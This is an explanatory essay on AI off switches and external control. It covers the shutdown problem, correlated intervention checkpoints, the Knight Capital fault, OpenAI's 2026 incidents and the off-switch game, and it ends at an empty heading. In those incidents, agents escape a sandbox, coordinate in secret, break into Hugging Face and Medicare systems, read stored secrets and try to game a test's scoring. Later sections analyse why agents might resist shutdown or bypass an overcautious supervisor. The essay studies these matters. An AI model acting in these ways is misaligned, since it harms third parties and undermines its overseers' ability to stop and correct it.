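# Off switches, regulatory oversight and the autonomy granted to AI systems

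## What it means to control an AI system from outside

An *off switch* is any technical means of stopping an artificial intelligence (AI) system, from a command that ends one session to the closing of a data centre. A common reply to fears about advanced AI is that they are unfounded because somebody will turn off a machine that misbehaves. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls this a natural objection to the claim that AI threatens human existence. Many people outside philosophy also hold this view, including President Trump, who said that people "always have something to stop them", as quoted in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* in September 2026.

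The reply rests on the *off-switch assumption*, the claim that humans could and would stop an advanced AI system before it did irreversible harm. The claim holds only if humans are able to stop the system, which is mostly a question of engineering, and would actually do so, which is a question of law, money and attention.

### External control, alignment and autonomy

An off switch is one form of *external control*, which is any means of limiting or stopping an AI system that does not depend on the system's own aims, such as control over its power supply, access and permissions, or legal restrictions. *Alignment* is the attempt to give the system the right aims, so that it does not try to do harm. A bank uses both approaches when it hires honest cashiers and also counts the till every evening, and the count works whether or not the cashiers are honest.

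Researchers draw the line between alignment and external control in slightly different places. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use "forward alignment" for safety through training and design, and "backward alignment" for monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls that reduce harm even when a system's aims are imperfect. External control in the sense used here falls mostly under backward alignment. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne separate the two more sharply. They list four ways in which humanity might survive the prospect of extremely powerful AI: science hits a barrier, humanity bans the research, the systems have goals that prevent them from destroying humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. The off-switch assumption relies on the last of these.

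*Autonomy* is the range of actions a system may take without a person approving them, whereas *capability* is what the system is able to do. A model that can write excellent attack software but only prints text for a human to read has high capability and little autonomy. A crude trading script with authority to spend a firm's money overnight has a lot of autonomy despite its low capability. The difference matters most for an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. Its operators choose which tools it gets and which steps need a person's approval. Autonomy becomes *excessive* when it is so wide that people can no longer detect, stop or reverse the system's actions in time. *Loss of control* occurs when a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it.

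### Grades of stopping

An operator can stop an AI system partly or completely. Throttling makes it take fewer steps per minute or run on fewer processors. Restricting it withdraws particular tools or permissions while the rest of its work continues. Suspending it halts it in a state from which the operator can resume it, and shutting it down ends it altogether. The milder measures disrupt less work, so people will probably use them sooner and on weaker evidence. But they also leave more of the system running, which is a bad trade if the suspicion turns out to be right.

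Stops can also vary in scope. "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the stop works even on an agent that tries to evade it, but Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them. Powerful systems have no single off button because they run across many computers at once, and turning off one server leaves the others running.

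Who can stop an AI model depends on where it runs. A trained model consists of its *weights*, a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. A *hosted model* runs only on computers that its *developer*, the company that trained it, controls or rents. Users reach it over the internet, so the developer can in principle stop it everywhere. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, and the developer has no technical way to recall those copies. The *deployer*, the organisation that puts a model to use, can always stop its own use but usually not anyone else's. Public authorities can issue a *shutdown order*, a legally binding instruction to slow, suspend or stop a system, but the people who must carry it out still need a working way to do so.

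### Turing's remark and Wiener's warning

The idea of the off switch is nearly as old as the electronic computer. On 15 May 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a short talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", on the Third Programme, the BBC's intellectual and cultural radio service. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) puts the audience for such a programme at around 90,000. Turing told listeners that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" (*Turing Quotes*, Turing Digital Archive). People might keep the machines subservient, he said, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel greatly humbled as a species.

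Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, reads the remark as a joke that also made good sense. Either way, it gives little support for assuming an off switch. Turing mentioned the switch only in a subordinate clause, granting it for the sake of argument while making a different point, and he did not explain how anyone would recognise a strategic moment. In another talk of about the same year, he said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In the 1951 broadcast he also denied that people who give a computer its orders must know what the consequences of those orders will be, which counts against easy confidence in the switch.

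In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener disputed the common inference that, because nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in, its makers can interfere and change its course at any time. Wiener was the mathematician who had popularised cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy from the record of past games and, after ten to twenty hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed it. Its makers could perhaps have worked out why it chose its moves, but only long after the game was over, when it was too late to change them.

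Wiener argued that stopping a machine takes information as well as force. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he no longer senses the position of his body. If a machine processes its data faster than people can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". The same problem can arise without such speed. In another of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory set to maximum output goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in the factory resisted the owner, and its switches presumably worked.

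Wiener concluded that where a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete, they should be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. In present terms, when external control fails, safety depends entirely on alignment.

### Five conditions for one successful stop

For a single attempt to stop a dangerous system to succeed, five things have to be true:

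1. People notice in time.
2. The system does not prevent the stop.
3. The switch reaches every running copy.
4. Someone has the authority to act.
5. The cost of stopping is bearable.

Confident statements of the assumption tend to spell out only the first. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who asked in 2016 whether humans would not notice an AI that was bringing about their extinction, and whether they would not "then go about turning these computers off". His first question is condition 1. His second takes the remaining four for granted. (By 2023 Schmidt himself was describing AI as an existential risk, though with malicious users rather than a rogue superintelligence in mind.)

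Noticing a fault "in time" means noticing it early enough to finish the remaining steps before the harm becomes irreversible, which is Wiener's point about the two time scales. The deadline therefore depends on the system. A committee has time to respond to a fault that spreads over months, but if it spreads in minutes, people can use only the responses they have already automated or rehearsed.

The second condition links external control to alignment. A power cut does not depend on a system's aims, but a shutdown command that the system's own software has to carry out may, and so may any switch that the system could disable or persuade its operators not to use. Researchers call the resulting design task the *shutdown problem*. Thorstad formulates it as the problem of building agents that shut down when people ask them to in specified circumstances, do not try to prevent the request, and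 otherwise pursue their goals competently. The last requirement makes the task difficult, since a system that does nothing useful is easy to stop. Some theorists expect capable agents to resist shutdown because most goals are easier to reach while still running. Thorstad thinks that existing arguments for this need substantial further assumptions before they support fears of catastrophe.

Controlling an AI system from outside depends partly on reaching every running copy. Ending one process on one machine achieves little if someone else is running the same weights elsewhere. Control also depends on whether people have the authority to stop the system and will accept the disruption. An engineer may have the password without the right to use it, and an official with the right may hesitate when hospitals or payment systems depend on the model. Partial measures help because throttling a service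 is easier to authorise and less disruptive than shutting it down.

Critics of the assumption usually challenge several of the conditions at once. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superhuman AI, argues that companies are slow to shut down a source of revenue, that a sufficiently clever system would hide its plans until it had escaped, and that by then it could be running on computers its owners do not control. The first argument does not depend on advanced technology. The other two assume a system that is good at concealment and motivated to hide its plans, which the page asserts more than it argues for.

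### Many chances to intervene

In its strongest version, the off-switch assumption is that people will have many opportunities to prevent a catastrophe and need to use only one of them well. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument from essays and interviews and call it "checkpoints for intervention". Its defenders grant that a *superintelligence*, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, might one day exist and that its goals might conflict with human ones. The argument is roughly that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints, including the decision to build it, the surrender of the resources it runs on, the creation of a fully automated economy, the grant of access to weapons of mass destruction, and the last chance to shut it down. Humans have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger at every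 checkpoint, so the argument concludes that they are able to keep the threat from materialising.

Blake Richards and co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, so it would want to keep people alive until machines could run the entire economy. They thought this was a distant prospect, with many milestones on the way.

Swoboda and colleagues object that a superintelligence could get past the later checkpoints: it could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks without being granted access, and store backups of itself in many places. Much of this follows from defining a superintelligence as an intellect that surpasses humans at planning, persuasion and hacking. Such a system will of course get past checkpoints that consist of human vigilance, but the same checkpoints keep more of their value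 against weaker systems. Swoboda and colleagues find the earliest checkpoint, the decision whether to build the system, more promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system before it exists and then cooperate in not building it. They doubt both will happen, and point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. The laboratories had no accident of their own to respond to at the time, which weakens this evidence.

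The argument also has a gap that doesn't depend on any premise about superintelligence. It moves from having an opportunity to prevent the threat to having the ability to prevent it, but the off-switch assumption requires somebody to take the opportunity and succeed. How reassuring it is to have many opportunities therefore depends on how likely each is to succeed and how correlated their failures are.

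Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five conditions holds with probability 0.95, independently of the others. One intervention then works with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.774, and fails with probability 0.226. If people get four chances to intervene, and these are also independent, all four fail with probability 0.226⁴, or about 0.3%. If these assumptions hold, this is a good argument for optimism.

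Now suppose the four chances share one cause of failure, so that whatever defeats the first defeats the rest. The probability that all four fail is then close to 23%, the same as for a single attempt. Intermediate cases sit closer to the bad end than one might guess. Suppose there is a one-in-ten probability that all the chances stand or fall together, and that otherwise they are independent:

| How the chances are related | All four fail | All eight fail |
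|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.3% | 0.0007% |
| One-in-ten probability of a shared fate | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Always a shared fate | 23% | 23% |

Doubling the number of checkpoints makes a very large difference in the first row and almost none in the other two. Whether the five conditions within one attempt are independent matters far less. If each holds with probability 0.95, the attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.75 and 0.95, however the conditions are related. One weak condition lowers the chance of success much more. If people notice in time in only half of attempts and the other four conditions stay at 0.95, a single attempt works about 41% of the time, and four independent attempts all fail about 12% of the time.

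The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests using several independent and overlapping layers of defence, so that if one fails, others still work. These layers are usually pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices whose holes rarely line up. Dung and Mai calculate how much independence matters for alignment techniques. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, they all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but once in ten if their failures coincide perfectly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past technological disasters, criticises the Swiss cheese model for treating failure as random when the structure of the system shapes the risk.

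Separate attempts to shut down an AI system could fail for related reasons. Four interventions may rely on the same monitoring software, so one blind spot could hide the problem each time. The same executives may have to approve each one, under the same commercial pressure. A failed attempt can also affect later ones. Once a copy of the weights is running on computers beyond the operators' reach, every later attempt faces the same problem. The checkpoints argument is strongest when the opportunities to intervene are far apart in time, controlled by different people, and based on different sources of information.

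### Two uses of the point about autonomy

Several of the checkpoints are decisions about what people hand over to AI systems. Both sides agree that an AI system can do great harm only if it can act on the world, and that much of its power to act comes from permissions people give it, but they draw opposite conclusions. Sceptics about catastrophe find this reassuring, because they think the danger requires a degree of autonomy that no sensible person would grant. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, imagines a doomsday computer that is "malevolent, universally empowered, always on, and tamperproof", and his advice is "don't build one". Richards and co-authors likewise argue that AI could cause physical harm only with access to the right infrastructure, and they urge people to stop any government that tries to give AI control over weapons of mass destruction.

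Others accept that an AI system would need people to give it broad power, and predict that people will. This can happen without anyone deciding to empower a machine universally. A company can remove one approval step because it slows the work, and its competitor can remove two. Swoboda and colleagues see a related pressure in AI development, where the prospect of profit gives companies a reason to play down risks and push ahead. They add that a sufficiently capable system might take access that nobody had granted, which would weaken the sceptics' case even if every operator were careful. Otherwise, the disagreement is about how people and firms behave when autonomy is useful and its risks are uncertain.

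## Whether people would notice in time

The first of the five conditions comes down to a comparison of durations. Counting from the moment a system begins to go wrong, a stop works only if

*detection time + decision time + stopping time < time to irreversible harm*

A fault is detected when somebody who could act learns of it, so an error message that nobody reads does not count. The time taken to decide includes any diagnosis that people insist on before they act. Many faults do a little permanent damage within seconds, so the deadline for stopping a fault is the point at which it has done more damage than people can accept. A brokerage and a hospital will set that point differently.

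The time a fault takes to do harm and the time people take to respond both vary from one incident to the next, and averages hide the bad cases. Suppose a fault takes six hours to do irreversible harm. Nine responses in ten take one hour, and the tenth takes a full day because the alert arrived on a Sunday. The average response takes 3.3 hours, well under six, but one fault in ten still does irreversible harm.

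Operators can shorten the time they need to notice and stop a problem, or lengthen the time before the harm is done. Better monitoring and rehearsed procedures do the first. Throttling the system does the second, even when nobody yet knows what is wrong. Some actions, though, do their harm almost immediately. In August 2026, the Australian government's cyber-security agency drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes (ASD 2026). The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the change. The harm was trivial, but it was immediate, so no alarm could have prevented it. Only requiring the assistant to ask for approval first, or giving it narrower permissions, would have helped.

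### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The fault at the American brokerage Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 involved ordinary trading software, and nothing in that software resisted the people who were trying to stop it. This makes it a good test of the timing condition on its own. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled the case. (Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.)

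Knight used an automated router to split up share orders and send the pieces to exchanges. In late July it installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had a disused function that no longer recognised when it had filled an order, so it sent out orders continuously after the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August. The router turned 212 small customer orders into some 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and took a short position of about $3.15 billion, and it lost more than $460 million on them.

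Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a stop after ten minutes would have limited the loss to about $102 million and saved about $358 million. This assumes that the loss grew evenly, which it probably did not. Large positions usually cost more per share to unwind than small ones, and the fault spread to more servers while Knight's staff were working on it. Both suggest that Knight lost less per minute early on, in which case a stop after ten minutes would have saved even more.

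Knight also had relevant information before the market opened but did not detect the problem. From about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the open, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of staff, naming the router and the disused function. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff did not generally read them.

Senior staff quickly noticed a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts when trading opened. But their monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits on each account, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from. The technology team tried to find and fix the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they made the natural first guess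 of undoing the latest change, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated the disused function on those servers as well and made the problem worse.

Knight therefore seems to have spent much of the 45 minutes on diagnosis. The SEC found that the firm had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and that it needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. If staff disconnect the system first and investigate afterwards, the investigation doesn't delay the disconnection. This requires a firm to decide in advance that it would rather occasionally interrupt good trades than let bad ones continue.

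An automatic limit would have been faster still. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares were piling up, but had not linked it to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted positions grew at an even rate, that rate was about $2.5 million a second, so a limit that blocked orders would have taken effect almost at once. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. A market access rule in force since 2011 required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under that rule.

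### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents malfunctioned while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do, and it ran the test in an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet. Agents got out of this environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

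The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Times in the timeline below are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
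| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent posting on an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a hacking test; on-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and take the service offline |
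| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first confirmed internal data from Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Last day of the attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data |
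| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, used an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages between them. In total, the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion.

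OpenAI first moved to stop the test eight and a half days after the first confirmed theft of data. The attack had ended six days before that move, so OpenAI's off switch played no part in ending it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face said in a blog post quoted by Scientific American that its own AI tools had been integral to detecting the intrusion. Many of the agents' runs also ended early on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish.

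The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and responders did not connect it to Hugging Face until the next day. The first stop came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert, and in that time agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as keys and credentials. Completing the shutdown took longer. OpenAI had blocked new launches of the test by 20 July and reported all work with the main model's family shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

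OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs about 46, 14 and 6 days before the breach, so a better alarm alone may not have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company both missed such signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June the alarm worked, and responders traced the activity to the right test but advised letting it run. On 5 July they intervened, and over two days they repaired the weaknesses they had found. The tests then restarted, and agents were on the internet within about a day. Like Knight's engineers, OpenAI's staff had misdiagnosed the problem. The company says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the agents' communication at the time.

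Hindsight makes these decisions look worse than they were. People who run hacking tests expect to see hacking, and ending the June run would not by itself have prevented the July one. OpenAI nevertheless concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In an earlier case, too, staff may have known about a problem while the company kept quiet. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Employees said they had known about it for weeks. If these anonymous accounts are right, what individual employees knew did not quickly lead to a decision by the company.

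Whether the inequality failed depends on the threshold for harm. Agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to limited internal data. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, but it could not make the copied data secret again, so by its own standards the agents were stopped more than a week too late. If only a catastrophe counts, nothing irreversible happened. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to learn how the hacking test scored its answers. The lack of a catastrophe gives optimists some reassurance, but it resulted more from the agents' narrow purpose than from how quickly their supervisors acted.

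### The Medicare portal

Detection can also come long after a system has finished its work. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament.

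OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, about 55 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September, by e-mailing an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for cyber-security tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the e-mail and three months after the break-in.

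Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the incident public. He said the agent did not appear to have reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), and he criticised OpenAI's response (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

An off switch could not have helped by August, because the agent had finished in June. The delay still mattered because Services Australia did not know for 83 days that its portal had a weakness that other agents or human attackers could have used. OpenAI knew for the last 29 of those days. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, and that it had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Knight's engineers had made much the same choice with far less time. Kwon also agreed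 that the break-in might never have been discovered without OpenAI's e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents had done things that nobody intended. The search through its records used about 7,000 specialised processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI deserves credit for searching, but any estimate of detection time based on known incidents leaves out faults that nobody has found yet. The time taken to detect those faults is still growing, so the estimate will be too short, perhaps by a lot.

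### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed its alarms and how its staff respond to them. It has expanded a system that checks the reasoning its models write out as they work, and the actions they take, for signs of deception, sabotage and similar behaviour. The company had long used such monitoring, but mainly on internal coding work, and it now aims to cover every setting in which a model has access to tools. It also aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour.

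Staff who receive a page then have 30 minutes of their own to determine conclusively that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the page.

Under the new rule, a test stops unless somebody can show that the alert was mistaken, whereas in June the test kept running because nobody thought it had to stop. The rule therefore limits the time spent deciding, and slow decisions caused much of the trouble at both Knight and OpenAI. It would still be too slow for a fault that moved as fast as Knight's, because it allows 30 minutes to notify and 30 minutes to decide, and Knight ran up its loss in 45 minutes, though an hour is quick compared with an attack that takes days to develop.

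Much depends on what counts as a false alarm. The staff who investigated the June alert attributed the hacking to a test of hacking ability. Under the new rule, a responder could reach the same explanation and clear the alert within the half hour. OpenAI says it is drawing up criteria for which kinds of behaviour require escalation, and the strictness of the rule will depend on them.

OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents had reached the internet three days before the breach, and many of them were soon exchanging messages about ways to cheat the test. If the alarm had come 24 hours ahead and staff had used their full 30 minutes, they would have had more than 23 hours left to carry out the stop. That should be ample for a single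 test, though it is much less than the four days OpenAI needed in July to shut down most of the model family.

METR did not check the claim. Its investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations of such incidents to establish, among other things, whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes.

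The simplest test would be for outside investigators to fix the monitoring system's settings, run it over the complete records from May to July, and note when it would first have paged a person. This would prove little on its own, because engineers who know what an incident looked like can build a monitor that catches that particular incident. The investigators would also need to try the same settings on cases the engineers had not used to design the monitor, such as staged exercises or incidents at other companies.

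Whether staff would notice a real problem in time also depends on the number of false alarms. METR says that the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose there were 30,000 runs and the monitoring system wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand. Staff would face 30 false alarms, or 15 hours of work at half an hour each, which a company of OpenAI's size can manage. At one in a hundred, they would face 300 false alarms and 150 hours of work, and would probably start dismissing alarms out of habit.

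None of this tests how the people who are paged respond, and in June the test continued after the alarm went off. OpenAI could find out how they respond now by holding unannounced drills, including at night and at weekends, and measuring the time from the page to when the last agent stops. The slowest time would be the most informative figure to publish.

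## Whether a system would have reason to resist being switched off

The faulty router at Knight Capital did nothing to keep itself running, so disconnecting it would presumably have worked at any point in those 45 minutes. A more capable system might try to prevent this. The standard argument that it would have a reason to do so goes back to *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), and the best-known version is in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019).

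### The chess robot and the coffee

The argument has four premises:

1. The system chooses whichever action it expects to do most for its goal.
2. For almost any goal, it expects to achieve less if people switch it off.
3. It understands that people may switch it off, and it has actions available that would make this less likely.
4. Nothing else in its goal counts strongly enough against those actions.

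If all four are true, the system will act to avoid shutdown. Omohundro (2009) said in *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk on the paper, that a robot built to play chess would try to stop people from unplugging it, because an unplugged robot plays no more chess. Russell imagines a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee, and remarks that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying switched on is an *instrumental* goal for both machines, one that matters only as a means to something else, so neither needs to fear death or wish to live.

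Simple learning systems have already learned to avoid dying in games without being programmed to survive. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which researchers trained agents to seek novelty in video games. Death only sent the agents back to the beginning of the game, but they learned to avoid it because the beginning had become too familiar.

The second premise has exceptions, and Russell claims only that it holds for "more or less any definite objective". A machine that has already delivered the coffee loses nothing when someone turns it off, so short tasks with a clear end give a system much less reason to resist than open-ended ones.

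Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. It is easy to grant for the chess robot because, as *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) points out, a simple chess-playing goal gives no negative weight to murder. But developers try to give their systems many aims at once. Thorstad objects that an agent may also care about human preferences and well-being, which could conflict with staying on, so survival may serve one of its goals without serving all of them taken together. He adds that a catastrophe would set back many of the goals an agent might have, so it takes still stronger assumptions to conclude that an agent would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause one.

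Omohundro argues that advanced systems will pursue their goals consistently. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources, so a system able to improve itself would remove such loops from its preferences. This supports the first premise, but it doesn't establish what the goals will be. A system that consistently cared about obeying its operators would also be free of such loops.

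Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call the existing arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and set out to formalise them. In a 2023 argument that Thorstad reconstructs, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar ask what a trained agent would do in a situation unlike any it met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. For any such goal that makes shutting down the best choice, another can be made by swapping the value it gives to being shut down with the value it gives to a state that the agent could return to repeatedly. The new goal fits the training equally well, but shutting down is no longer best if the agent cares enough about the distant future. Each additional state of this kind gives another goal that favours staying on, so the probability that the agent will choose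 to shut down can become very small.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if its training never mentioned albino snakes. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour ordinary requests to stop will probably honour many unfamiliar ones. This seems a fair objection to the theorem, but it is less reassuring about the situations that differ most from training, which may include the most dangerous ones.

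### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues looked for a kind of agent that would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their agent tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The human's decision to switch it off is therefore useful evidence that it was about to do something bad.

In the game, the agent is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. It doesn't know *U*, but it has beliefs about how probable the different values are. It can do one of three things:

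- Act without asking. This is worth E[*U*], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Defer, by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the agent off. A human who judges correctly allows the action only when *U* is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

If the human judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the other two options, because max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0. Deferring is strictly better if the agent thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. The table shows two cases, where *e* is the probability that the human makes the wrong decision.

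| Option | *U* is +10 (probability 0.6) or −20 (0.4) | *U* is +10 (probability 0.99) or −20 (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who judges correctly | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability *e* | 6 − 14*e* | 9.9 − 10.1*e* |

In the left-hand case, the action is too risky to take without deferring to the human, but deferring keeps the 60% chance of gaining 10 and removes the chance of losing 20. In the right-hand case, the agent is 99% sure that the action is good, so deferring is still better, but only by 0.2. This is the expected loss that the human would prevent (0.01 × 20), and it would fall to zero if the agent were completely sure.

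A system gains from deferring to a human only if the human's decision depends on whether the system's proposed action is good. If the switch worked at random, deferring would never beat the better of the other two options, which are acting without asking and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Because the car has a clear task and the toddler has poor judgement, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

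Adults also make mistakes. In the right-hand case, a human who errs with probability *e* allows a good action with probability 1 − *e*, which contributes 9.9 × (1 − *e*), and allows a bad one with probability *e*, which subtracts 0.2*e*. Deferring is therefore worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. Acting without asking is worth 9.7, so it is better than deferring once *e* exceeds about 2%. In the left-hand case, switching itself off is better for the agent than deferring only if the human errs more than about 43% of the time.

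Almost all of the loss in the right-hand case comes from good actions that the human wrongly stops. If the human only ever erred by letting bad actions through, deferring would be worth 9.9 − 0.2*e* and would never be worse than acting. This agent therefore has a reason to bypass the switch if its supervisor is overcautious, but not if the supervisor is merely inattentive. This is awkward for rules like OpenAI's, under which staff pause anything they cannot clear within 30 minutes, because such rules deliberately accept some mistaken stops. That is sensible when nobody knows what a system is doing, but it would give a confident agent like the one in the model more reason to get round the rule.

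The agent's view of the stakes matters just as much. If the bad outcome in the right-hand case were −500 instead of −20, acting would be worth 4.9, and deferring would be better unless the human was wrong more than about a third of the time. So an agent can be 99% confident and still have good reason to accept correction, if it thinks the outcome in the remaining 1% of cases would be bad enough.

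Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants, so that it won't resist being switched off, reduces its value to the people using it. The loss grows as the agent has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that in their model the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about *U*. An agent with other sources might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

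Later work has made the model more general. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the agent might have and any pattern of human error, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves the original results again for agents that use machine learning to infer what a human prefers. But the whole approach assumes an agent that is already trying to do what is best for a human, whereas external control is supposed to work when a system's aims are wrong. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls creating such an agent a difficult open problem in itself.

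### Neth's two objections

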